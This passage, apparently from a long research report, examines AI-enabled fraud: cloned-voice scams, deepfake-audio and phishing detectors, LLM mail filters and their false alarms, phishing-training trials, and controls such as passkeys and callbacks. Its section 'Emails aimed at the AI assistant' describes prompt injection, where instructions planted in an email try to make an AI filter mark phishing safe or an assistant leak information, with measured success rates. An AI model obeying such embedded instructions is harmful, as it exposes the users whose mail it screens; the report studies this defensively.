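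The figure of 50 is hypothetical, and real victims have more to go on than a short clip. Some learn the truth when they reach the relative who supposedly called. But a survey misses people who still believe the call was genuine, and it doesn't measure how many calls the scammers made. Crime complaints that mention AI also depend on victims' guesses. The companies that commission such surveys sell protection, which gives them a reason to publicize the highest figure.

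A trial could provide better evidence. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest using ViKing in a company's own security training, and a company could extend that to cloned voices. Employees would consent in advance, as in an email trial. Some would get a call from a human stranger, some from an AI with a stock voice, and some from an AI with the cloned voice of a manager who had given permission. All callers would make the same request over ordinary phone lines, and the researchers would compare compliance rates.

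A study would need about 300 people to answer in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between compliance rates of 20% and 30%. At ViKing's prices, 300 calls cost about $115, so money is no obstacle. Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers frighten parents with calls that imitate a child in trouble, so those scams would remain untested.

### Whether software can hear the difference

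Automatic detectors look for traces that speech synthesis leaves in a recording. A detector gives each clip a score, and its operator sets the threshold above which a clip is flagged as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips. Researchers usually rate detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real clips wrongly flagged. A rate of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance.

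Detectors do extremely well on some benchmark recordings and much worse elsewhere. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives results for one baseline detector on three collections, with different amounts of compression of the kind that audio files and internet calls use. The figures are probably equal error rates in percent:

| Recordings | Uncompressed original | Moderate compression | Heavy compression |
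|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, a standard research benchmark | 0.34 | 5.65 | 7.97 |
| "In the wild" recordings | 8.28 | 10.94 | 25.13 |
| "Fake or Real", a 2019 collection | 11.35 | 24.47 | 35.78 |

The detector's error rate is 24 times as high on real-world recordings as on the benchmark, and heavy compression then triples it. A company could truthfully advertise the detector as more than 99% accurate even though it is wrong about one recording in four under worse conditions.

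Phone lines also make cloned voices harder to detect because they carry a narrower range of frequencies. In *SONAR* (2025), a detector's equal error rate rose from about 6% on audio sampled 16,000 times a second to about 50% at 4,000. Ordinary phone lines use 8,000. Retraining on audio with the same limits restored most of the accuracy, so a phone company that trained a detector on its own calls should get much better results.

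Retraining has its own risks. In the October 2026 study of compression, one version of the detector was also trained on speech that an AI-based compression program had rebuilt. Its average error on wild recordings that had passed through seven such programs fell from 23.5% to 19.2%, but its error on the untouched originals rose from 8.3% to 9.3%. The researchers warn that such training can teach a detector to treat compression itself as a sign of fake speech, and so to flag real people on poor connections.

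*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) looks for differences between real and fake speech that survive transmission. Of 36 measurable features, 33 showed statistically significant differences, but only four differed by a large margin. All four describe the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. A detector using only these four had a nearly constant error rate across seven transmission conditions, while one using all 36 became unstable on narrowband phone lines. The simpler detector isn't accurate enough to work alone, and the researchers propose it as an aid for forensic analysis.

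#### Better results, and how far to trust them

Müller and Choong report a much more encouraging figure. Their detector correctly classified 94.5% of the clips in their game, compared with 68.7% for the players and only slightly below the 95.5% in 2021. Its accuracy exceeded 99% on four of the ten families of speech systems but was only about 84% on two others. One of those two uses the same basic technique as large language models and, according to Müller and Choong, dominates freely available speech software.

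The researchers built the detector in-house and trained it partly on unpublished data. If that data included speech from systems in the test, the score would overstate how well the detector handles a new system. They acknowledge that detectors generally do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of fakes. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech and whose voices were among those tested. Even so, the comparison with human players on the same clips is good evidence that software can detect cues that people miss.

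People may still be better than detectors at recognizing genuine speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes a study by Warren and colleagues (2024) in which human listeners correctly identified real recordings as real more often than several detectors did.

False alarms matter a great deal on the phone, because nearly all calls are genuine. If one call in 1,000 used a fake voice, 100,000 calls would include 100 fakes. A detector that misses 8.28% of fakes and wrongly flags 8.28% of real callers would catch about 92 of them and flag about 8,270 real callers, so about one alarm in 90 would be right. If both error rates were 0.34%, as on the benchmark, more than one alarm in five would be right. An operator could set the detector to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more fakes.

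Most detectors also analyze finished recordings, whereas a victim needs a warning during the call. *PITCH* proposes giving a suspicious caller an audio task that live voice-changing software handles badly, much like the puzzles websites use to block bots. People and software would then judge the response together. This could suit a bank's call center better than a family, since few people would test a caller who sounds like a relative in distress.

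Better evidence would come from testing detectors on recordings of actual phone calls, with fakes from systems released after the detector was trained. Researchers would report how many fakes the detector catches when it wrongly flags, say, one genuine call in 10,000. That false-alarm rate is closer to what a phone company could tolerate than the equal error rate is. Such testing is still at an early stage. Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*, studied the related task of identifying which system made a fake, and found that earlier research had paid little attention to phone speech.

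### Voice recognition at banks

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. The software measures how closely a caller's voice matches the customer's stored recording, not whether the speech is fake, so a good clone should pass for the same reason it fools a friend.

Tang and Groh's data suggest how easily this could happen. They tested how well eleven publicly available speech models could tell whether two of their recordings had the same speaker, counting a clone as the person it imitated. The best four models had equal error rates below 2%. Of the 900 same-speaker pairs, 400 involved a clone. If the error rates cover all 900, each of the four models rejected fewer than 18 pairs, and so accepted at least 95% of the clones, compared with 59% for human listeners.

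Software that recognizes speakers very well may therefore be easier to fool with a clone than a person is. Tang and Groh propose also training such software on human judgments, so that it flags clones that people would hear as somebody else. This training would not help it catch clones that also fool people.

These were research models, and a bank's own system may also include a fake-speech detector and other checks. But Figueiredo and colleagues cite several demonstrations of synthetic speech defeating voice authentication. In one, described in a 2023 Vice article, the journalist Joseph Cox got into a bank account with an AI-generated voice. One success isn't enough to show how often such attempts work, or whether banks have since fixed the weakness. Banks could test this by cloning consenting customers' voices and calling their own systems over ordinary phone lines, then publish how many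 of the clones got through.

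## Can software catch AI-written phishing?

Some language models recognize nearly all AI-written phishing when asked to look for it. Published tests don't show that they can do this without blocking more legitimate mail than an employer would tolerate. As with detectors for cloned voices, nearly everything a filter examines is genuine, so false alarms can outnumber attacks even when the error rate on genuine mail is low.

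### What a filter can see

A mail filter can check who sent a message, where its links lead, who else received it and how it is worded.

Email authentication checks which domain (the part of an address after the @) sent a message. A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and can add a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiving server checks both, which makes it hard for a criminal to send mail from a bank's exact address. The criminal can still register a similar-looking domain, and mail from it will pass, because authentication doesn't check whether a domain's owner is honest.

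A filter can therefore check how old the sender's domain is and what the message's links do. A domain registered last week has no record of legitimate use, and a link may lead to a copy of a login page. A provider with many customers can also compare messages across mailboxes. If 5,000 people get the same message from a server that has never sent mail to any of them, the provider can block it in every mailbox after the first few complaints.

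AI mainly makes the text of a phishing email less useful as evidence, because clumsy wording no longer gives it away. Filters that compare mailboxes also lose a clue, because recipients no longer get identical text, but other patterns remain. Czybik and colleagues sent their 3,310 automatically tailored emails from only 12 invented senders, or about 275 emails per sender. A filter monitoring the whole university could have detected a dozen strangers writing to hundreds of people within two weeks. An attacker who writes to three people at a small company leaves no such pattern.

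### 97% in one test, almost nothing in another

Heiding and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender's address, subject line and text of 381 emails. They asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that each was suspicious, and counted 50 or more as a detection. Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing, which is 353 of 363 emails, and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o, a rival model from OpenAI, did far worse on the same question:

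| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, sent to the volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |

Overall, GPT-4o caught about a quarter of the phishing. Its average score for the emails Claude wrote for invented people was 24, compared with 22 for legitimate mail, so a lower threshold wouldn't have helped much with those emails.

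Claude's perfect score on the 301 AI-written emails is limited evidence that it can catch AI-written phishing in general. The same tool wrote all of them from the same instructions, so a detector that recognizes one will probably recognize most of the others. Claude could also see more than the prose. When the researchers asked for its reasons, it often cited the sender's address, which was also the volunteers' most common reason for suspicion.

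The wording of the question seems to have helped. In a smaller test with 20 emails, Heiding and colleagues asked five models about the intention behind each email and how suspicious it seemed. The models caught much more phishing when asked about suspicion. With that question, Claude sorted all 20 emails correctly, but a model from the French company Mistral began flagging legitimate emails as well. The larger test used only the suspicion question, so it can't show how much the wording contributed to the 97.25%.

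At Braunschweig, by contrast, the university's commercial filter flagged 1 of 3,949 emails, or 0.03%. This figure is hard to interpret because Czybik and colleagues also report putting their sending server on the filter's allowlist to keep it from flagging anything during delivery. If the filter still scored every message and the allowlist only overrode the result, the figure measures whatever checks the filter still ran. But it is nearly worthless as evidence about detection if the filter let allowlisted mail through unexamined. The researchers may also have run a separate test without the allowlist.

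The number 3,949 doesn't settle the question because it doesn't match the number of tailored emails the system generated (4,010), the number of those the researchers sent (3,310), or the number of emails of all kinds that arrived (6,929). BIFOLD concludes from the study that current defenses aren't equipped for such attacks. That may be true, but the filter result is weak evidence for it until the researchers explain how they got that result.

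The volunteer trial offers a cleaner comparison because Heiding and colleagues sent the emails to ordinary accounts that were not exempt from filtering. In pilot tests, mail providers blocked several old phishing emails, and the failure notices indicated that their content was the reason. The providers blocked none of the 51 AI-written emails, while Claude flagged all 51 when asked.

The choice of emails can't explain that gap, but the live filters had less to find than they would in a real attack. The links led to a harmless survey, as the Braunschweig links led to a training page, so a filter that followed them would have found nothing malicious. The filter in the NCSC's case stopped 1,750 of 1,800 emails, but those were part of a mass mailing that carried malware. The domains in the volunteer trial were newly bought, which might have made filters more likely to block their emails, but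 they also had no history of abuse and sent very little mail.

Providers will also lose customers if they block genuine invoices and job offers, whereas Claude could call an email suspicious without consequences. Their filters therefore have to let doubtful messages through unless the evidence against them is strong.

### A million legitimate emails a day

Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that a detector is safe to use. If Claude wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail, it would still get 18 in a row right about one time in 20. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the highest plausible error rate. Here, the highest plausible false positive rate is 3/18, or about 17%.

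Suppose an organization receives a million legitimate emails a day. At that false-positive rate, Claude would wrongly flag about 167,000 of them. If about 1% of all mail is phishing, the industry estimate that Heiding and colleagues use, the organization would also receive roughly 10,000 phishing emails. Claude would catch about 9,700 of those, so only about one in 18 of the emails it flagged would be phishing.

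Claude's actual false positive rate was probably much lower than 17%, since its average suspicion score for the legitimate emails was only 15. But the rate would have to be about 1% for half of the alarms to be right, and about 1 in 10,000 for 99% of them to be right. By the same shortcut, a test would need 30,000 legitimate emails without an error to establish a rate that low.

False alarms also add to the cost of screening. Heiding and colleagues calculate that screening every email with a leading model pays for itself once phishing makes up between 0.69% and 2.56% of mail, depending on the model. Those figures use their lowest estimate of how often a click earns the attacker money. At their highest estimate, the threshold falls below 0.2%. Their formula compares the losses prevented with the price of running the model and leaves out the cost of wrongly flagged mail.

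False alarms could easily cost as much as the model. If each one takes someone a minute to sort out, it costs about 58 cents at the American wage of $34.55 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use elsewhere. A false positive rate of 1% would then add nearly $6 per thousand legitimate emails, compared with the $3 to $9 it costs to have the model read them. Blocking a customer's order could cost far more.

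### Newer models still raise many false alarms

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok-3 on a public collection of emails. On equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, the models were 95%, 94% and 88% accurate, respectively.

The results looked worse when the researchers made phishing rarer. In a set of 180 legitimate and 20 phishing emails, between 16% and 66% of the emails that a model flagged were legitimate, depending on the model and the instructions. Phishing made up 10% of that set, still ten times the 1% estimate. The instructions had a large effect here too. Giving the models a checklist of warning signs, such as urgency and bad grammar, produced worse results on average than simply asking whether the email was phishing.

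On another set, with 170 legitimate emails in English, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of them, GPT-4o 10.0% and Grok-3 24.1%. The 2.4% is four emails, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. That rate is also consistent with the earlier result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a detector that wrongly flags 2.4% of legitimate emails would classify 18 out of 18 correctly about two-thirds of the time.

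Hasan and colleagues then translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude's average false positive rate rose tenfold, to 24.1%, while GPT-4o's rose to 13.7% and Grok's to 43.3%. Translation may have made genuine emails read strangely, so mail originally written in those languages might be wrongly flagged less often. Still, an international company can't assume that a filter tested in English would work for all its staff.

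A test of more recent systems produced even more false alarms. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with Jev 1.13, a model that returns only a decision and a confidence level. Jev was the most accurate of the four on 1,500 emails. It caught 98% of the phishing, but its published scores imply that it flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails, or 38%.

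This is weak evidence about how well current models read email, because the models were not given the text, only the sender's address, the subject line and a few summary facts, such as the number of spelling mistakes and whether there was a link. The test is better evidence that cost is no longer much of an obstacle to screening every email, since judging 1,000 emails with Jev cost only 1.5 cents.

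The next table applies these rates to the organization with a million legitimate emails a day. It assumes, in the detectors' favor, that each one catches all 10,000 phishing emails.

| Source of the false positive rate | Rate | Legitimate emails flagged per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upper limit | 17% | 167,000 | 6% |
| Hasan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24,000 | 29% |
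| Hasan and colleagues, GPT-4o | 10.0% | 100,000 | 9% |
| Hasan and colleagues, Grok-3 | 24.1% | 241,000 | 4% |
| Malik and colleagues, Jev 1.13 | 38% | 382,000 | 3% |
| A hypothetical good filter | 0.01% | 100 | 99% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 2.4%, an employee who gets 50 legitimate emails a day would have about one flagged every day. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better than those in the table, but they would have to cut the best of these rates by a factor of more than 200 to match the last row.

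Information about whom the recipient usually writes to, and about what, should help a filter recognize genuine emails that look odd. Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, gave language models this kind of context and cut one model's false positives by two thirds. The same reduction would lower Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate to 0.8%, or about 8,000 emails a day in the example.

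A filter can reduce false alarms further by using the model only on doubtful emails. If authentication and past correspondence cleared 99% of a million legitimate emails, only 10,000 would reach the model, and at a 2.4% false-positive rate it would wrongly flag 240 of them. However, these checks would also clear an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account.

### Rewritten and unfamiliar emails

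Attackers can also use AI to reword phishing that filters already recognize. Hasan and colleagues took 189 phishing emails that their models had caught and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business English. Claude Sonnet 4 then missed 24 of them (12.7%) and GPT-4o missed 8 (4.2%). Grok-3 missed none, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of legitimate mail, so it may have caught some of the rewritten emails only because it labels so much mail as phishing.

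Specialized detectors seem to have more trouble. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, tested five detectors from universities and five from industry. It scored each on how well its verdicts matched the truth, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no better than guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on AI-written emails than on human-written ones. The best detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and the score of SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31.

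The two kinds of email came from different collections, so AI writing may not explain the whole drop. Chen and colleagues better isolated the effect of rewriting by having software reword the same 1,600 phishing messages in several ways. The best detector scored 0.74 when the software mostly swapped synonyms and 0.46 when it rewrote the messages freely.

Detection also depended on which AI model wrote the phishing. The best detector caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, a Chinese model, while another caught 87.8%. Yet both scored about 0.20 overall on those emails, which implies that the second detector also flagged a large share of legitimate mail.

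Opara and colleagues built that second detector, which judges emails by their writing style. Heiding and colleagues report that it was 96% accurate in its developers' own study. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, it never scored above 0.23 on eight sets of AI-written or reworded phishing. Another detector, which Bethany and colleagues built alongside their trial of phishing from hijacked accounts, scored about zero. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that a detector, probably this one, identified 98.96% of AI-written phishing in its developers' tests.

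Chen and colleagues deliberately tested these detectors on unfamiliar mail without retraining them. A detector learns patterns in the emails it trains on, so its scores can fall sharply on other mail even if the original results were correct. An employer's incoming mail is also unfamiliar, so the lower scores are a better guide to how a detector would perform if installed without retraining.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its detector reached 94.26% accuracy and held up well against AI-written and deliberately altered phishing, which suggests that developers can prepare detectors for both. But accuracy is a poor measure of a mail filter, because if 1% of mail is phishing, software that lets everything through is 99% accurate.

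Honest people's use of AI may be a longer-lasting problem for text detection. Chen and colleagues measured persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority and scarcity. In human-written mail, these techniques were useful warning signs because phishing used them more than legitimate mail did. In AI-written mail the difference largely disappeared, because AI made legitimate messages more persuasive too, often by more than it did phishing. As more people use AI to polish ordinary emails, filters will lose some of these warning signs even if attackers change nothing.

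None of this directly measures the largest commercial filters, which combine text with the other evidence. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier research in which AI rewording substantially lowered detection by Gmail's spam filter and by Proofpoint, a commercial email security service. Heiding and colleagues also report that Opara and colleagues got phishing written by GPT-4o past the filters of major providers. These findings agree with the 0 of 51 in the volunteer trial. But outsiders can only send test messages and see what arrives, so they can't count the real attacks a provider stops or the genuine emails it blocks by mistake.

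### Emails aimed at the AI assistant

Using a language model to read mail gives attackers a new target. The model receives its owner's instructions and the text of the email together, and it may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. Researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker might try to get an AI filter to classify a message as safe, or get an assistant that manages someone's mail to reveal information. In the second case, the attacker may never need to deceive the person.

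Hasan and colleagues tested the simpler attack, which targets filters. They took the 189 reworded phishing emails and added several kinds of instruction meant to make the model call the email safe. They report success rates of 2.9% against Claude Sonnet 4, 1.6% against Grok-3 and 1.1% against GPT-4o.

Without the instruction, Claude missed 12.7% of the same emails and GPT-4o missed 4.2%, so adding it made both models more likely to catch the phishing, presumably because an email containing instructions for a filter is suspicious in itself. Only Grok, which had missed none without the instruction, did worse with it. In a separate test on 1,000 ordinary phishing emails, Grok missed 12.3% with an added instruction, but Hasan and colleagues don't separate out the emails it would have missed anyway.

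Assistants that act on mail by themselves may be more exposed. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) examines how the standing instructions an operator writes for an assistant affect whether it falls for phishing. With some valid instructions, assistants failed more than 97% of the time. The researchers had searched for instructions that would make the assistants fail, so this figure is a worst case, not a typical failure rate. It also isn't comparable to the 9% to 20% of people who fall for phishing in drills, because drills don't involve a similar search for ways to make employees fail. The result does show that standing instructions alone can turn a safe model into an unsafe assistant.

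Identical assistants are likely to share weaknesses, so an email that works on one could work on thousands. But the supplier can also fix all of them at once. Which matters more will depend on how quickly suppliers notice attacks that no person may have read.

### A fair test of filters

Researchers could answer most of the open questions by running a detector that scores every message in an organization's live mail but blocks nothing. They would add three kinds of test phishing emails: ordinary ones, ones tailored by a skilled person, and ones tailored by a current AI model. These emails would come from new domains with no allowlisting and link to a dummy login page that a link-following filter could detect.

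The researchers would fix the false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000 and report how much phishing the detector catches at that setting. A million legitimate emails would produce about 100 false positives, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 20%. Someone would have to read the flagged emails to confirm which were legitimate, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

They should also run the detector three ways: with the text alone, with everything except the text, and with both. Microsoft and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that filters don't depend much on prose. If that is right, the detector should catch AI-written and human-written phishing equally well without the text. If it does much worse on the AI-written emails with the text alone, AI does help attackers write text that is harder to detect, though a filter that also uses other signals might still catch the emails.

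The test would need repeating every few months with new AI models and new domains, since attackers would adapt to any filter that worked. To resolve the doubt about Braunschweig, the researchers could run a much smaller experiment, sending 300 of their tailored emails to consenting staff without the allowlist. If the filter caught none of them, its true detection rate for such emails would almost certainly be below about 1%.

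## Training, and defenses that do not depend on spotting the fake

Phishing training made employees about 2 percentage points less likely to click in the best trial so far. A more convincing email can raise clicks by far more. Controls that limit the damage after someone is fooled therefore look more promising, but they do little for people who willingly send a criminal their own money.

### What the large trials found

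Many employers give staff an annual security course and run embedded training, in which anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email lands on a page explaining the mistake. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied both at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. They randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and followed them through eight monthly simulations in 2023. In four groups, people who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, and in the fifth they saw only an error message.

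On average across the ten emails in the trial, 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. After adjusting for factors such as which email each person received, the researchers found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%. Everyone also had to take the annual course, so the trial measures what the training pages added to it. The course itself made no visible difference, as employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

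An improvement this small barely hinders an attacker who needs only one click. At these rates, the chance that at least one of ten recipients clicks falls from 77% to 72%. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Some took a video course, some took the course plus interactive exercises, and a control group got no training until after the test. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. Of the trained staff, 10.5% clicked and 9.7% reported the email, compared with 9.8% and 8.9% of the untrained staff. Neither difference was statistically significant.

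The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, because compliance rules left only 462 people in the control group. With so few, the result is compatible with anything from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one 3.5 points higher, a range that includes the hospital's result. Reliably detecting a gap as small as the hospital's from one round of emails would take about 5,500 people in each group.

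Training may backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. In the group that saw a training page after clicking, 801 people fell for two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group that didn't. The researchers suggest some people may have thought the page meant the company had protected them from a real attack.

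*Breaking Bad Email Habits* offers another possible explanation, based on 17 drills with 19,341 university employees. People who clicked in one drill clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of the gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page also seems to have raised the chance of clicking next time, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. People may learn from a drill that clicking has no consequences. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report phishing largely removed the effect, while pages that pointed out clues in the email slightly increased it.

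### Why other studies look better

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much larger benefit. During 2024 they sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months.

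But the program had no untrained group for comparison, and the choice of emails alone can produce a fall that large. Success rates for the emails in this study ranged from 0% to 36%. In the hospital trial, 31% of the untrained group clicked on an email about vacation policy and 9% on one about benefits enrollment. At those rates, an employer that sent the vacation email in January and the benefits email in June would see clicks fall by 71% without training anyone.

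Tóth and colleagues note that their follow-up course was compulsory, whereas the training in the 15-month trial was voluntary. However, Ho and colleagues cite a later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that making training compulsory doesn't make it more effective. That trial did find a small benefit from training, but people who got only an email warning of consequences for failing future tests did just as well. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists, which would also fit the sharp effect of warnings given minutes before the automated ViKing calls.

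Experiments with volunteers tend to favor training too, partly because volunteers do the training. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on the material. At the hospital, more than half of visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees finished the material only 24% of the time.

Hospital employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were offered one and didn't finish. They may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues think this isn't the whole explanation, because people who finished a static page showed no such benefit. That is some evidence for interactive lessons, but answering every question takes more patience than reaching the end of a page, so the two groups of finishers may have differed in how careful they were.

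The training may also have had a larger effect on the people who saw it than the hospital's average shows. Only people who clicked saw any training. If the number of people who had clicked at least once grew steadily, about 30% of the trained groups had already seen a training page by the time of a typical later test. If the whole 1.7-point improvement came from them, their click rate fell by about 6 points. So training could be worthwhile for the people it reaches and still barely change an organization's overall risk.

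### Counting passwords and reports

A click often does no harm by itself, so trials that count only clicks could miss some of training's benefit. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that recommends also counting leaked credentials and users' reports of the attacks. The analysis very probably comes from Pistachio, a company whose report on phishing simulations was in the news the same day and made the same argument. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) says Pistachio's report covers 123,692 users at 648 organizations.

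Clicks rose during the first six months of a training program, as the tests became harder and more frequent. Between six and twelve months, clicks fell by 27% and credential leaks by 41%. The share of clickers who then gave up a password therefore fell by about a fifth, which a count of clicks alone wouldn't show. Reports fell by 19%, but there were 1.8 reports for every click at twelve months, up from 1.3 at three months.

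This is weak evidence that training works, because the stages cover overlapping but different groups of users and the comparison starts from the stage when clicks peaked. The advice about what to count is still good. Ho and colleagues, for example, can't tell whether their trained employees were more likely to stop when they reached a fake login page.

One alert employee can protect the others by reporting a suspicious email. Seventeen of the emails in Rozema and Davis's trial drew both clicks and reports, and nine of those were reported before anyone clicked. The typical report took 21 minutes.

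It is less clear that training increases reporting. In an earlier poster covering about 4,000 employees, Rozema and Davis (2025) said that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. In the larger trial, the increase was 11%, which could easily be due to chance.

Employee reports also protect less against small, tailored attacks. If each recipient has a 9.6% chance of reporting an email, as in the larger trial, an email sent to 30 people has about a 95% chance of being reported at least once, compared with 26% for an email sent to three. When AI writes a different email to each employee, a report exposes only that one email, and the security team has to find the rest through shared senders or links.

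### Training against AI-tailored emails

No one seems to have published a trial comparing how trained and untrained people respond to AI-tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues sent such emails to university staff who receive regular training, but had no untrained group. They report that tailoring multiplied clicks by 2.74, so training would have to cut clicks by about 64% to offset that increase. The fairer comparison, which covers only people with public profiles, gives a multiple of about 1.8, so training would have to cut clicks by about 44%.

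The hardest emails in Rozema and Davis's trial are the nearest substitute, since they contained few mistakes and suited the recipients' work. They drew clicks from 15.0% of recipients, compared with 7.0% for the easiest. Training seemed to help 9 to 10 percentage points more with hard emails than with easy ones. The net benefit was smaller than that, because trained staff apparently clicked more on easy emails. The result also rests on only about 170 untrained people who got a hard email, so it supports running another trial more than it supports buying training.

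The content of the training probably matters too. Lessons in spotting bad grammar lose their value when AI writes clean prose. Even before that, clues in the text may not have helped much. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) varied the clues in simulated phishing emails sent to more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Overall, 7.2% clicked and 16.8% reported the email, and preliminary survey results suggest that the type of clue made no difference to clicking.

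Francia and colleagues recommend teaching people that personal details don't prove a message is genuine, and that they should check it through a website or contact they already know. Their survey participants were often suspicious of requests to verify an account or send a document, even when the message looked professional. That suspicion should work better against AI than looking for spelling mistakes.

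Employers can also use AI to write the lessons. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) presents an AI coach that turns detected phishing into personalized lessons. In a short pilot, the coach led to higher quiz accuracy than a commercial course. But Ho and colleagues cite studies in which quiz gains disappeared within one to five months. A better test would randomly assign staff to verification training or no training, send both groups generic and AI-tailored phishing emails three months later, and count how many people in each group entered their passwords and how many reported the emails.

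### Controls that work after someone is fooled

Ho and colleagues think an organization with limited money would probably get more from technical controls than from training, though they didn't test any. The main controls interrupt an attack at different stages:

| Control | What it interrupts | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking spoofed calls | Delivery of calls that display a false number | Calls from real numbers or messaging apps |
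| Passkeys | The theft of a login on a fake page | Fraudulent payments and weak account recovery |
| Least-privilege access | The spread from one account to other systems | Anything the victim's own account may do |
| Calling back on a known number | The request, before anyone complies | Requests that nobody checks |
| Bank checks on the payee | Payment to an account in the wrong name | Accounts in a plausible name |
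| Payment delays | The criminal's escape with the money | Victims who still believe the story afterward |

**Blocking spoofed calls.** A phone company can check whether a caller is entitled to use the number shown on the recipient's screen, and block the call if not. This stops a stranger from displaying a bank's real number, much as email authentication protects the bank's address. The check works equally well whether the voice is real or cloned, and it becomes more valuable as software makes calls cheaper. Criminals can respond by moving to apps such as WhatsApp, which they used in the Italian bank fraud. A fair evaluation would compare phone companies that adopt blocking at different times, and would count losses through messaging apps as well as calls.

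A passkey replaces the password with a secret key on the user's device. The device uses the key only for the website that registered it, so a fake page gets nothing the criminal can reuse. A code sent by text message is weaker because the victim can type it into the fake page or read it to a caller. Ho and colleagues also suggest password managers.

Stolen logins do a lot of harm. Rozema and Davis cite campaigns in 2022 and 2023 in which the group Scattered Spider compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organizations. If AI gets more people to click phishing links, passkeys become more valuable, because they protect even people who click. Attackers may then turn to account recovery, for instance by calling the IT help desk in an employee's cloned voice. An employer could measure the net effect by switching departments to passkeys in random order and counting hijacked accounts, including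 those lost through the help desk. If criminals normally hijack 1% of accounts a year, about 4,700 people per group would be enough to detect a halving of that rate.

**Least-privilege access** means giving each account only the access its owner's job requires, so a thief who takes over a receptionist's account can't open the payroll system. Czybik and colleagues recommend it along with dividing the network into sections that an intruder can't easily move between. Both measures should matter more now that it is practical for attackers to send tailored emails to junior staff. An employer could test them by simulating break-ins from randomly chosen accounts and recording how much an intruder could reach from each.

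**Calling back.** Voice cloning makes a callback more valuable, because recognizing a voice no longer proves much and a criminal who imitates the boss still can't answer the boss's phone. But someone has to make the call, and the criminal will say the deal is confidential or the number has changed. Shelton leaves the check to each employee. An accounts department could instead set its payment system to refuse new bank details until a second person confirms them by phone. Sending simulated supplier requests to departments with and without that rule would show how much it helps.

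**Checks on the payee.** Before sending a transfer, a bank can compare the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account. If a scammer posing as a builder gave the customer a money mule's account details, this check would reveal the mismatch. A persuasive scammer can explain this away, perhaps by saying the account belongs to a parent company, and AI lets him have that conversation with many victims at once. Banks could measure how often such explanations work by randomly either warning customers about a mismatch or blocking the payment, then comparing fraud losses and the number of genuine payments stopped.

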